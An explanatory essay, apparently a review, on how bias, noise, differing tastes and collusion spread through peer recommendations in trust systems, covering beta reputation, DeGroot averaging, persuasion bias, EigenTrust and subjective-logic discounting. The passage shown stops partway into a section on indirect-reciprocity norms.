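# How Bias and Subjectivity Spread Through Peer Recommendations in Trust Systems

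## How agents build reputation from one another's reports

Trust and reputation systems are methods for deciding whom to rely on when nobody can check everyone in person. Online marketplaces use them, and file-sharing networks have used them to avoid corrupt files. People also judge reputations without software. *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* (Giardini, Balliet and colleagues, 2021) points out that in large groups, where few members can watch all the others, much of the information about reputations comes from gossip. Gossip means passing on an opinion of an absent third party, whether first-hand or heard from others.

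In the standard case, a buyer must choose a seller she has never dealt with. The seller is the *target*. The buyer has no *direct evidence* (anything learned from her own dealings with the seller), so she asks others. Each one who answers is a *recommender*, and each answer is a *recommendation*. The buyer, seller and recommenders are all called *agents*, since any of them may be a program. The buyer combines the recommendations into an overall opinion of the seller, the seller's *reputation*, and gives some recommenders more weight than others. The recommenders rely on other agents in the same way. The *trust network* is the graph of who relies on whom, and how heavily.

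*Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (Yu, 2016) cites a finding by Barber and Kim that an agent's own experience serves it best in the long run, while other agents' reports give it an accurate picture sooner. Their comparison excluded biased reports, which is a major limitation.

### Four ways a report can mislead

Suppose four flatmates buy a washing machine from the seller. It works well but arrives two days late, which by the buyer's own standards would deserve four stars out of five. Ines gives five stars because she misremembers the delivery date, though her mistakes are as likely to lower a rating as to raise it. Tom gives five because he adds a star for every seller, to stay on good terms with any he may need again. Priya gives two because she minds lateness most and took a day off work to wait for the machine. Karl gives five because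 the seller paid him.

Ines's error is *noise*, random error with no preferred direction. Tom's is *bias*, a systematic push in one direction. Priya has made no error. Her rating differs from the buyer's because of *subjectivity*, a difference in taste or standards between honest people. Karl is lying. From the numbers alone, the buyer can't tell Ines, Tom and Karl apart, and the only rating that looks out of line is Priya's, although she is honest and careful.

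For the honest recommenders, the gap between a report and the buyer's own verdict splits into parts:

report − buyer's verdict = difference in standards + bias + noise

If the buyer averages a hundred reports, the noise shrinks to about a tenth, provided the slips are independent. The other two parts shrink only to the extent that they point in different directions for different recommenders. If everybody shades upward like Tom, the average stays too high no matter how many reports the buyer collects.

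More ratings fix the problem with Ines's reports but do little for the rest. For Tom, the buyer can learn his habit from sellers they have both used, then subtract a star from his ratings. This works less well when ratings across a whole site are skewed the same way. Yu and Singh (2002), in *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce*, cite evidence that eBay ratings were almost always positive and that buyers' and sellers' ratings were highly correlated, which suggests that users returned favours and punished complaints. When nearly every seller has a top rating, subtracting a constant doesn't separate good sellers from mediocre ones.

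A fixed correction fails for Priya too, because she is harsh only on late sellers. The buyer would have to work out how Priya's standards relate to the buyer's own and convert the rating accordingly, which is called subjectivity alignment. Discarding the rating would lose useful information, especially for a buyer who also hates waiting.

Karl is harder to correct for, since he can change his behaviour once he knows how the buyer does it. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) recounts how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, built up by making honest sales and praising each other. Yu describes shops on Taobao, a large Chinese marketplace, that used software and staged sales to inflate their standing. The colluders mostly promoted their friends, because they had too many rivals to smear. The usual defences are to change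 the incentives for lying, or to ignore or down-weight suspect recommendations, which is called *filtering*. A crude filter that drops whoever disagrees with the majority would remove Priya but not Karl.

Yu lists self-interest and differing criteria among the causes, along with outdated experience, which could apply to any of the flatmates' cases. A recommender may report accurately on how a seller used to behave. The remedy is to give reports less weight as they age.

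### Trusting the advice and trusting the service

The buyer has to judge her recommenders as well as the seller, and a good opinion of someone in one role doesn't carry over to the other. Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, gives the example of a car owner who asks a friend to name a good mechanic. She needs to trust the friend's knowledge of mechanics and his honesty about it, but not his ability to repair cars. Trust in someone as a source of recommendations is *referral trust*, and trust in the mechanic's work is what Jøsang calls *functional trust*. In his account, a path from the car owner to the mechanic is valid only if the last link is functional trust, every earlier link is referral trust, and all the links share a consistent purpose. If she trusts the friend to mind her child, and he trusts the mechanic with his car, that doesn't give her a reason to trust the mechanic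 with her child or her car.

Working designs often blur the difference between trading reliably and rating others reliably. In Jøsang and Ismail's system, a central office weights each agent's feedback by that agent's own reputation. Agents earn that reputation in transactions, so a reliable seller's ratings of others also count for more. Feedback from an agent with no record counts for nothing, and feedback from one with a thousand good reports counts almost in full. This is a sensible guard against throwaway accounts, but the men with the fake painting had deliberately built up a good record.

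### One score for all, or one for each

A reputation is *global* if everyone sees the same score, as with a seller's percentage on a marketplace. It is *personal* if each agent has its own score, based on the recommenders it trusts and weighted as it chooses. This distinction doesn't depend on where the scores are computed. A central server could compute a separate score for every user, and EigenTrust, a scheme for peer-to-peer networks, produces one set of scores for all members. A person can also reasonably disagree with a global score. As Jøsang observes, someone can sensibly say "I trust you despite your bad reputation", since the speaker may know more than the crowd.

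Which kind is better depends on whether there is a single true score to find. A file containing a virus comes close to having one, because all users agree it is bad, but users disagree about music. Jøsang warns that if ratings of taste go into a system built for ratings of reliability, the system will treat differences in taste as differences in reliability, and the scores may mislead. An average can also hide disagreement entirely. On his five-level scale, ten ratings of "average" produce a point score of 0.5, and so do five ratings at the bottom plus five at the top.

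In *Controversial Users Demand Local Trust Metrics*, Massa and Avesani examined data from Epinions, a review site whose members could mark each other as trusted or distrusted. A significant portion of users were trusted by many members and distrusted by many others. Massa and Avesani argue that no global agreement about these users can exist, so there is no single correct value for a method to predict. Jøsang and Ismail go further, arguing that no target has an objective reputation, only a reputation as seen by a particular agent. Yet their rule for combining feedback adds up everyone's reports as if all had measured the same thing. Lim, Kang and colleagues (2021) conclude in *On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World* that trust values should reflect individual preferences and not a universal standard.

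When ratings are subjective, a score should be judged by how close it comes to the rating a particular user would give after dealing with the target herself. Suppose half of all buyers would give a chronically late seller two stars and the other half would give five. The global average tends toward 3.5, which is off by a star and a half for every buyer, and collecting more ratings won't reduce that error. A personal score based on ten like-minded recommenders, each with random errors of about one star, would typically be off by only a third of a star.

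Personal scores also have drawbacks, because the buyer has to find those ten people and then hears mostly from them. Massa and Avesani (2007), in *Trust Metrics on Controversial Users*, call the extreme of global scores "tyranny of the majority" and the extreme of personal scores "echo chambers".

### The beta formula, and counting the same thing twice

To combine reports an agent needs some arithmetic, and the best-known version is Jøsang and Ismail's. It treats each dealing with the target as good or bad and estimates the chance that the next one will be good:

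score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

The formula is the mean of a beta distribution, which is a standard way to represent an unknown probability. Before any evidence, all probabilities are treated as equally likely, and the score is 1/2. Each experience then shifts the distribution. If one recommender reports five good purchases and one bad, and another reports three good and one bad, the buyer adds the counts to get eight good and two bad. The score is (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.75. The raw proportion would be 0.80, but the added 1 and 2 pull the score towards 1/2. This effect shrinks as evidence builds up, so with 80 good and 20 bad the score is 0.79.

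Two refinements matter in practice. A half-satisfied customer can split a report between good and bad. A *forgetting factor* can shrink all earlier counts each time a new report comes in, which reduces the weight of old experience but also limits how high a score can go. With a factor of 0.9, even a seller with an endless perfect record can't score above about 0.92, because the shrunken counts never add up to more than ten reports.

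Adding counts is valid only if the reports are independent, and Jøsang and Ismail require that nobody's feedback be counted more than once. Gossip easily breaks this condition. Suppose a neighbour has bought from the seller once and was pleased. That one good experience gives the seller a score of 2/3, or 0.67. The neighbour tells three friends, and each of them mentions the good experience to the buyer without saying whose it was. Although nobody has lied or exaggerated, the buyer counts three good experiences instead of one and arrives at 4/5, or 0.80, the same score that seven good sales and one bad sale would give.

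The buyer also becomes overconfident in her estimate. The standard deviation of the beta distribution, which measures her remaining doubt, falls from 0.24 to 0.16 although she has learned nothing new. A bad first impression would spread in the same way, lowering the score from 0.33 to 0.20. If the neighbour habitually rounded up, as Tom does, all three friends would repeat the same inflated opinion, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

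Krishnamurthy and Hoiles (2015), in *Online Reputation and Polling Systems*, call this "data incest". In their example, the report comes back to its author. A diner rates a restaurant as excellent, a second diner goes there influenced by that rating and agrees, and the first diner takes the agreement as confirmation and posts another good rating.

They also work out when a system can correct the error. Their method weights opinions using only the graph of who has heard from whom, and some weights may be negative. In the neighbour's case, the buyer would add up the friends' three reports and subtract the neighbour's own report twice, so that it counts once. But she can't subtract it because she has never heard from the neighbour. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles prove that exact correction is possible only if every opinion that needs a non-zero weight reaches the agent directly.

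In theory, Jøsang's rule keeps one person's opinion from being counted several times. People should recommend only from first-hand experience, or remove what they heard from others before passing on a view. Three friends repeating a neighbour's opinion would have to name the neighbour or keep quiet, which is not how people usually talk.

There is less evidence on how often the conditions for double counting arise among people. In an experiment reported by Krishnamurthy and Hoiles, 36 students worked in pairs to judge which of two arrays of circles had the larger average diameter, and each could see the other's last answer. In 79% of 1,658 trials, the answers passed between partners in a pattern that could cause double counting. In 21% of the trials, such a pattern occurred and at least one partner changed an answer. The researchers say they can't be certain that double counting caused any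 of the changes. The experiment's design also made such patterns easy to produce, so the 79% is not an estimate of how often they occur elsewhere.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Research on how these distortions spread draws on five kinds of evidence. A mathematical proof shows what follows from its assumptions, but real agents may not meet them. Giardini and colleagues complain that most formal models of reputation and cooperation treat hearsay as being as accurate as direct experience. Simulations let a researcher plant a known share of liars and measure the harm, though the researcher also decides how the liars lie. By Yu's count, over 80% of the trust-management papers at three leading AI conferences between 2002 and 2012 used simulations. Experiments on people can establish cause, because the experimenter controls who sees whose opinion, but the tasks are often artificial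 and the stakes low. Records from working sites involve real users and real stakes, but Yu notes that they often lack ground truth about what those users did or intended, and nobody can rerun the site with one thing changed. With AI agents, a researcher can change one message and run the same model again, and the model may be one that people actually use. The results are specific to that model and its instructions, however, and may not carry over to its successor.

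## Mathematical models of repeated averaging

A hundred reports cut random error to a tenth only if the recommenders err independently, and people who read the same reviews or talk to each other rarely do. Suppose n recommenders rate one seller. They share a bias b, each one's noise has variance s² (its average squared size), and the noise of any two has correlation r, which is 0 if their slips are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same slip. The mean squared error of their average is then

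error = b² + s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

If n reports each have variance s², pairwise correlation r and the same bias b, the variance of their average is the sum of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², divided by n². This simplifies to rs² + (1 − r)s²/n. The bias adds b² to the mean squared error because averaging identical biases leaves them unchanged. Only the (1 − r)s²/n term shrinks as more reports come in.

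Suppose trust is rated on a scale from 0 to 1, and recommenders share a bias of b = 0.1. Their reports also contain noise with a standard deviation of s = 0.2 and a correlation of r = 0.25 between any two recommenders. The mean squared error is then 0.050 for a single report, 0.023 for an average of ten, and 0.0203 for an average of a hundred. It cannot fall below 0.020, however many reports are averaged. Half of that minimum comes from the bias, and the other half comes from noise that the recommenders have in common.

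Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, express the loss as the smaller number of independent sources that would be as informative as a given set of dependent ones. Leaving bias aside, ten reports with a correlation of 0.25 are about as informative as three independent reports, and no number of such reports can be more informative than four (1/r, where r is the correlation). A buyer who already has ten would learn more from one independent report than from another ninety correlated ones, provided she gave the independent report enough weight.

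The formula takes the correlation r as given. But agents create this correlation when they exchange opinions, and calculating how much weight each initial opinion retains requires tracking the exchanges round by round.

### DeGroot averaging

The standard model of such a conversation goes back to the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974. Each agent starts with a numerical opinion of the target. In every round it replaces that opinion with a weighted average of the latest opinions of the agents it listens to, usually including its own. The weights form a table W, in which row i lists how heavily agent i relies on each agent, and every row adds up to 1. If x(t) is the list of everyone's opinions after t rounds, then

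x(t + 1) = Wx(t)

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, give two conditions under which everyone ends up with the same opinion. Every agent must listen to every other, directly or through other agents, and opinions must not cycle. Two agents who each adopt the other's last opinion, for example, will swap views for ever. The cycling stops if even one agent in a network keeps some weight on its own current opinion. If two camps ignore each other, the first condition fails, and each camp can settle on its own opinion.

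The final shared opinion is a weighted average of the starting opinions, and an agent's weight in that average is its *influence*. Call the list of influences v. The conversation must end in the same place whether one starts from x(0) or from Wx(0), because the second is the same conversation one round later. So vx(0) = vWx(0) for any starting opinions, which requires

v = vW

A list with this property is a left eigenvector of W, scaled here so that its entries add up to 1. Each agent's influence is the sum of the influence of everyone who listens to it, each multiplied by the weight they give it. An agent therefore has more influence when the agents who rely on it are themselves influential.

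Take three agents judging a seller whose true quality is 0.6. B and C report 0.6, but A is biased and reports 0.9. They weight one another as follows:

| Listener | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A's influence, v, must satisfy v = 0.8v + 0.5(1 − v), so it is 5/7, and B and C have 1/7 each. All three end up at 5/7 × 0.9 + 2/7 × 0.6, or about 0.81. A plain average of the three reports would have been 0.70, so repeated averaging roughly doubles the error, from 0.10 to 0.21.

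Averaging also hides the error quickly, because the agents soon almost agree. The gap between A and the other two starts at 0.30 and falls to 0.09 after one round, 0.03 after two and less than 0.01 after three.

The bias of the final opinion is the average of the agents' biases, weighted by influence. Unequal influence makes the final opinion less reliable even when no agent is biased, because A's random errors then count five times as much as B's. With these weights, combining three independent reports reduces random error only as much as averaging 1.8 equally weighted reports would.

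### When a large crowd reaches the truth

Golub and Jackson study what happens as the network grows, assuming that each agent starts with an independent, unbiased estimate of the truth. Everyone's final opinion approaches the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential agent shrinks to zero. This is because random errors cancel in a large crowd unless one agent's error keeps a fixed share of the total weight.

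If listening is always mutual and each agent divides its attention equally among its contacts, an agent's influence is its number of contacts divided by the sum of all agents' contact counts. In such a network, the group can be misled only if some agents have disproportionately many contacts.

Other networks fail in less obvious ways. Suppose a million agents replace B and C. Each still gives A a weight of 0.5, and A still gives the rest of the network 0.2 in total. A's influence remains 5/7, because it depends only on how much weight A receives from each agent and how much it gives to others. Golub and Jackson give a similar example in which followers can cut the weight they give a central agent almost to nothing without gaining influence, if the central agent cuts the weight it gives them at the same rate.

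They also describe a queue in which each agent gives most of its weight to the agent in front and a little to the agent behind, while the agent at the head relies mostly on itself. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the head has about eight-ninths of all the influence, however long the queue is. Only one other agent listens to the head directly, so counting followers would not reveal this influence. Gossip that travels along a chain has roughly this structure.

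Two properties together rule out such failures. No small group may receive vastly more weight than it gives to outsiders, and small groups must spread at least some of the weight they give over nearly the whole network. Golub and Jackson admit that these properties can be hard to check. Quick agreement does not show that they hold, since agents who all copy one agent agree at once but share that agent's error. A group can also get close to the truth slowly, as happens when everybody relies almost wholly on themselves and spreads the remaining weight evenly.

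The theorem applies only to noise. A bias that everyone shares survives in a network of any size, even if influence is equal. Differing biases may cancel out, but they won't if the influential agents lean one way, as they might if sellers pay popular reviewers.

The theorem also assumes that every agent starts with an estimate, but most members of a marketplace have never dealt with a given seller. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) extends DeGroot's model to agents who start with no opinion. Each informed agent in effect has a territory made up of the agents closest to it, and its report counts roughly in proportion to that territory's share of the network's links. A network that would reach the truth if everyone started with an estimate can then fail to do so, because the territories of a few early reporters may cover most of the network.

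### Persuasion bias

Averaging in this way is reasonable in the first round. If each agent has one independent reading with normally distributed noise, the best estimate is an average that gives more weight to the more precise readings. By the second round, however, A's and B's opinions each contain part of the other's, so an agent who applies the same weights again counts some evidence twice.

DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, use the term *persuasion bias* for the failure to allow for such repetition, as when the neighbour's one good purchase is counted again over many rounds. In their model, an agent's influence over the group depends on its connections as well as its accuracy. Opinions on many separate issues also end up lying along a single line, like a left–right spectrum. In a trust network, the same two camps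 would then disagree about one seller after another.

Double counting doesn't always distort the result. *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks* (Brandts, Giritligil and Weber, 2015) restates a theorem by DeMarzo and colleagues for the case where all starting estimates are equally precise. The final opinion makes the best use of those estimates if and only if the network is *balanced*, meaning that each agent receives a total weight of 1, including the weight it gives itself. In a balanced network, every agent's evidence is repeated equally often. The three-agent example is not balanced, because A receives 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.8, while B and C receive 0.6 each.

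Brandts and colleagues also work through a network of four agents, each of whom divides its weight equally among itself and the agents it listens to. Their influences are 38%, 7%, 19% and 36%. The agents with 19% and 36% each have two listeners besides themselves, but the one with 36% has more influence because one of its listeners is the most influential agent, whom all the others listen to.

A source outside the network can gain from persuasion bias too. *Social Connectivity, Media Bias, and Correlation Neglect* (Denter, Dumav and Ginzburg, 2019) models voters who all read one biased newspaper, each learn something independently, and then share what they know while ignoring the overlap. In a simplified version with plain averaging, a voter with ten friends ends up with eleven independent observations, including her own, and eleven copies of the newspaper's report. If she treats all twenty-two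 as separate, the newspaper gets half the weight instead of the twelfth it would get if counted once. Having more friends doesn't reduce the newspaper's weight, because each friend adds another copy of its report along with one independent observation.

### Agents who never update

Now suppose that A gives itself a weight of 1. A stays at 0.9, B and C keep moving towards it, and everyone ends up at 0.9. The weight that B and C give A affects only how long this takes. If each gave A 0.01, the gap would halve about every 69 rounds, but it would still close. If two agents with different opinions each give themselves a weight of 1, consensus is impossible, and agents who listen to both settle somewhere in between.

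An agent doesn't have to be completely stubborn to determine a group's final opinion. Banerjee and Compte (2022), in *Consensus and Disagreement*, study a rule by Friedkin and Johnsen in which an agent mixes a fixed share m of its own first opinion into every update. If one agent does this, everyone else follows DeGroot's rule, and there are no transmission errors, that agent's first opinion determines everyone's final opinion, however small m is. Only that agent keeps adding its first opinion back in, so the influence of the others' first opinions fades over repeated updates.

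Anchoring also protects against bias that accumulates as opinions are retold. Banerjee and Compte model agents who mishear one another, each with a bias that persists from round to round. Under DeGroot's rule, their opinions then almost always drift without limit. If every update by A, B and C came out 0.01 too high, their shared opinion would climb by 0.01 a round and pass the top of the scale after 19 rounds. A bias in a first report does limited damage by comparison, because averaging alone can't move the final opinion outside the range of the starting ones.

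Anchoring stops the drift, but the resulting error can still be many times larger than the original one. For example, two agents might start with the same opinion and each mishear the other's opinion as 0.01 higher than it is. If only one agent anchors itself, with m = 0.1, it ends up 0.18 above its initial opinion. If both do, each ends up 0.09 above.

Agents who choose m to make their own final opinions as accurate as possible do anchor themselves, and even small errors justify a good deal of anchoring. The chosen m varies with the cube root of the error variance, so a variance a thousand times smaller reduces m only tenfold. Agents still anchor less than would be best for the group, because each ignores how its own anchoring limits the errors that reach others. Banerjee and Compte compare three network shapes and find that a star does worst, because the central agent passes the same errors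 on to everyone.

This model assumes that agents have sensible incentives and that there is one well-defined truth, but real agents may be stubborn for worse reasons. Still, some lasting disagreement in a trust network may be a sign that its members are protecting themselves from one another's errors.

### EigenTrust

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) uses the same mathematics to compute reputations for peers, the members of a file-sharing network. The aim was to keep corrupt files out of these networks.

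Each peer i tallies its satisfactory downloads minus its unsatisfactory ones for every peer j it has downloaded from. It sets negative tallies to zero and divides the rest by their sum. The result, cᵢⱼ, is the share of i's trust that goes to j. For example, tallies of 3, 1 and −4 become shares of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

This step, called *normalisation*, stops a peer from gaining power by handing out enormous scores. Someone like Tom, who inflates every rating, might turn those tallies into 4, 2 and −3. His shares would then be 0.67, 0.33 and 0, which blurs the difference between the first two peers but adds no trust to the system. Normalisation leaves favouritism towards one peer unchanged. It also loses information, as Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge. A peer with a terrible record gets the same zero as a stranger, and equal shares might mean that both peers are excellent or that both are mediocre.

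To judge a peer k it has never met, i asks the peers it trusts and weights each answer by its trust in whoever gave it, adding up cᵢⱼcⱼₖ over all j. If C is the table of shares and cᵢ is peer i's own list, this amounts to multiplying cᵢ by Cᵀ, which is C with its rows and columns exchanged. Asking friends of friends means multiplying by Cᵀ again. After enough rounds, every peer arrives at the same list t, which satisfies

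t = Cᵀt

This is the equation v = vW with C in place of W. A peer's reputation in EigenTrust is therefore the influence it would have if the peers used their trust shares as weights in DeGroot averaging.

The basic equation has a weakness: a group of peers who trust only each other absorbs trust and never gives any back. Kamvar and colleagues therefore have the designer name some *pre-trusted* peers. The list p divides a total of 1 among them, and every peer must give them a fraction a of its trust:

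t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

Peers who trust nobody use p as their whole list. The extra term also guarantees that the calculation converges if p is chosen suitably.

Four peers form two pairs, A with B and C with D. Here a = 0.2 and p is spread evenly over all four peers. Each peer gives its partner 0.5 and each of the other two 0.25. By symmetry, every peer scores 0.25.

Now C and D raise their mutual share to 0.8 and give A and B only 0.1 each. Let u be the score of C and of D, so that A and B each score 0.5 − u. C receives 0.8 of D's trust and 0.25 from each of A and B, which gives

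u = 0.8 × [0.8u + 0.5(0.5 − u)] + 0.05

The solution is u = 0.33, which leaves A and B with 0.17 each. C and D now score nearly twice as much as A and B, though they haven't provided better files. Two peers who love the same obscure music and download mostly from each other would produce the same numbers without conspiring, so later repairs based on clustering have difficulty distinguishing collusion from shared taste.

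If the designer pre-trusts only A and B, the gap narrows to 0.26 each for C and D against 0.24 each for A and B, because the designer's preference for A and B roughly cancels the effect of C and D's raised mutual share. Had C and D kept their original shares, pre-trusting A and B would have given C and D 0.20 each and A and B 0.30 each. If the designer had mistakenly pre-trusted C and D after they raised their mutual share, they would have received 0.39 each, and A and B 0.11 each.

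Pre-trusted peers can also conflict with Golub and Jackson's condition. However large the network grows, these peers jointly hold at least a fraction a of all the trust, so if there are only a few of them, their influence can't shrink to zero. With a = 0.2, the peers the designer chose have at least a fifth of the influence over everyone's reputation, and any bias they share stays in the scores. Kamvar and colleagues advise choosing very few, to avoid including a malicious peer by accident, but this concentrates the influence further.

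In their simulations, EigenTrust nevertheless worked well against crude attacks. When 40% of the peers formed a malicious collective, about 87% of downloads were corrupt without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. With EigenTrust, the share was about the same when malicious peers acted separately. The researchers attributed these remaining corrupt downloads mostly to honest peers' mistakes, such as forgetting to delete a corrupt file they had downloaded. The simulations included three pre-trusted peers, all honest, and Kamvar and colleagues note that without such peers a malicious collective greatly inflates its scores.

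One side experiment had twenty honest peers and no malicious ones. Each peer always downloaded from the available source with the highest score. One peer became the source of almost every file it could supply, but it was a different peer in each run of the simulation, so its high score reflected early luck. Choosing sources at random, with probability proportional to their scores, largely solved the problem.

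### Where the assumptions fail

Agents in DeGroot's model never change their weights, an assumption Golub and Jackson call rigid. If B and C noticed that A's ratings ran high, they could rely on A less. To reduce A's influence from 5/7 to an equal third, each would have to cut the weight it gives A from 0.5 to 0.1, because A gives their ratings so little weight. But the bias would be hard to notice, since after three rounds nobody disagrees with A. B and C would need direct evidence or a record of what A reported before the conversation began.

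Experiments can test whether people use anything like fixed weights. Brandts and colleagues observed laboratory groups in which the weights on different people's evidence came close to the model's predictions as participants gained experience. They also discuss an independent experiment in which people who listened to more sources had the most influence, whereas the model predicts more influence for people with more listeners. Not every model uses averaging; in Kawakatsu's gossip model, agents copy one another's verdicts.

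The assumption of a single true value is more damaging for reputations. Suppose that A is unbiased and honestly values the seller at 0.9, while B and C honestly value the same service at 0.6. The arithmetic is unchanged, and all three still settle on 0.81. That is 0.09 too low for A and 0.21 too high for B and C, even though each agent's first opinion was right for that agent. A perfectly balanced network would bring them all to 0.70, which is also wrong for each of them. Anchoring helps here too. If every agent kept half its weight on its first opinion, A would end up at 0.86 and the others at 0.69.

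EigenTrust has a partial remedy for differing tastes. Kamvar and colleagues suggest that a peer can blend the global score with its own tallies to avoid a source that has served it badly but pleases everyone else. This works only for sources the peer has already tried, and for others it still relies on the network's average taste.

EigenTrust also uses one number for both the quality of a peer's files and its referral trust. Kamvar and colleagues justify this by arguing that peers who supply honest files are likely to report honestly too. They then simulate an attack on that assumption. Some malicious peers, the "spies", build up high scores by supplying only good files, then give all their trust to accomplices who supply corrupt ones. The spies can't be detected from the files they supply, since those files are all good. By supplying about 500 good files, the attackers got about 5,000 corrupt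 downloads into the network. Attackers who each supplied a mix of good and corrupt files managed about 2,500 for the same effort.

Honest peers can also break the assumption, because a peer with an excellent music collection may judge other people's collections carelessly. EigenBench, which applies the same equation to language models that rate one another, similarly relies on models that answer well also being good judges. A system could keep two scores and base referral trust on how well a peer's past recommendations matched what others later found. It would then have to decide whose findings to use, and where tastes differ, that choice depends on which peer wants the recommendation.

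## Mathematical models of gossip and chains of referral

In DeGroot's model, agents blend every opinion they hear into their own. A buyer who hears about a seller third-hand can instead discount the report, giving it less weight the more people it has passed through, or adopt it whole and repeat it as her own view.

### Discounting along a chain

Jøsang's subjective logic, a probability calculus for unreliable sources, is a well-known method of discounting. An opinion about a target has three parts that add up to 1. *Belief* (b) is the weight of evidence that the target is trustworthy, *disbelief* (d) is the weight of evidence that it isn't, and *uncertainty* (u) stands for missing evidence. A fourth number, the *base rate* (a), is the probability the agent would assume with no evidence at all. The overall probability that the target is trustworthy is

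probability = b + a × u

These opinions are another form of beta scores. If good and bad are the numbers of good and bad experiences an agent has had with a seller, the agent's opinion has b = good/(good + bad + 2), d = bad/(good + bad + 2) and u = 2/(good + bad + 2). With a base rate of 1/2, the opinion's probability equals the beta score.

When one agent hears another's opinion, she multiplies its belief and disbelief by her own belief in the recommender as a source, t. Whatever this removes becomes uncertainty:

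new b = t × b
new d = t × d
new u = 1 − t × (b + d)

Suppose the buyer asks Ana, Ana asks Ben, and Ben has bought from the seller eight times. Two purchases went well and six went badly. Ben likes the seller and excuses four of the bad ones, so he reports six good and two bad. The buyer's belief in Ana as a source is 0.8, and so is Ana's belief in Ben.

| Opinion of the seller | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Probability |
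|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's report | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Ana's, after one discount | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| The buyer's, after two | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.63 |

Uncertainty more than doubles along the chain, but belief stays at three times disbelief because t multiplies both. An honest report would have put disbelief at three times belief and left the buyer with a probability of 0.37. Discounting weakens Ben's bias but doesn't correct it, so the buyer still thinks a bad seller is probably good.

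A buyer's own experience can easily outweigh a weak report. Her opinion, converted back into counts, equals about 1.6 good purchases and 0.5 bad ones. If she now buys twice from the seller and is disappointed both times, her estimated probability of a good purchase falls to 0.42. If she had taken Ben's report at full strength, it would still be 0.58.

This protection weakens when many reports share the same bias. Ten such chains, each ending in a different customer who makes excuses for the seller, add up to about 16 good purchases and 5 bad ones. The probability is then 0.73, higher than Ben's own 0.70. The result is the same if all ten chains lead back to Ben and the buyer doesn't notice.

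### Objections to passing trust along

A discounting rule assumes that trust can pass along a chain. Falcone and Castelfranchi argue in *Transitivity in Trust* that it often can't. In their account, people trust someone to do a particular task because they believe that person is able and willing to do it and that circumstances allow it. Their example is a patient who trusts her doctor, who trusts a mechanic. If garages regularly swindle the doctor, she has little reason to trust his choice of mechanic, even if he is good at medicine. People also differ in how much assurance they need, so a reckless recommender may trust someone on evidence that wouldn't satisfy a cautious listener.

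Jøsang's distinction between referral trust and functional trust resolves much of this objection. But Falcone and Castelfranchi criticise him directly in *Trust in Agent Societies* (2010), a volume of workshop papers from AAMAS, a conference on software agents. They quote a passage in which Jøsang takes distrust of a recommender to mean that the recommender consistently reports the opposite of what he thinks. They object that this concerns only sincerity, and that a completely sincere recommender can still be a very poor judge.

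The criticism is a little unfair, since Jøsang's own mechanic example requires the friend to know about mechanics as well as to be honest. Still, the single number t has to cover both qualities, and failures in them call for different corrections. Reversing a report works only on someone who reliably says the opposite of what he believes. It would fail with Tom, who adds a star to every seller's rating, because it would turn all his praise into criticism, even where the seller deserves the praise. It would also fail with an incompetent judge, whose report would still be unreliable after being reversed.

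Falcone and Castelfranchi conclude that trust in someone's willingness to do good work carries over to a new customer only if his reasons for doing it apply to that customer too, as they would if he simply wanted the money. Suppose a woman recommends her mechanic to a friend, but the mechanic is her cousin and takes special care over her car. Her report can be honest, competent and accurate about everything she saw, and still mislead the friend, to whom the mechanic owes nothing. The error arises because the mechanic treats the two customers differently, so bias, noise and differing standards can't explain it. Falcone and Castelfranchi add that being relied on can itself make a person try harder, and that a second person's reliance may not have the same effect.

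Delegation causes a similar problem. In another of their examples, John trusts Mary to organise a scientific meeting, and she hands registration to Peter. A successful meeting doesn't show that Peter would do as well for John, since Mary may have been covering for Peter's mistakes.

Falcone and Castelfranchi's arguments are conceptual, and they offer no data on how often trust fails to carry over. But the arguments give good reason to doubt any system that keeps one trust score per agent and multiplies scores along a path. At a minimum, t should be specific to judging the task in question, and sometimes it should depend on who is asking.

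### Why private opinions undermine cooperation

Discounting assumes that listeners weigh opinions carefully, whereas in many models of gossip an opinion is either good or bad and the listener copies it unchanged. It isn't clear which is closer to what people do. Giardini and colleagues list how people form reputations from "imperfect, biased inputs" among the field's unsolved puzzles.

The copying models come from research on *indirect reciprocity*, in which people help strangers because helping earns a good reputation and a good reputation attracts help. In the usual game, a donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. *Discriminators* help recipients they consider good and refuse the rest, while *defectors* refuse everyone. Observers then judge the donor according to a social norm. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022), in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy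 and private assessment*, compare four common norms, which differ only in how they treat dealings with a bad recipient:

| Norm | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Simple Standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |
| Scoring | good | bad | good | bad |

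Stern Judging requires donors to refuse help to recipients with bad reputations. Under Simple Standing, donors earn a good reputation whether or not they help such recipients, while under Shunning they earn a bad one either way. Under Scoring, the recipient's reputation does not affect how the donor is judged.

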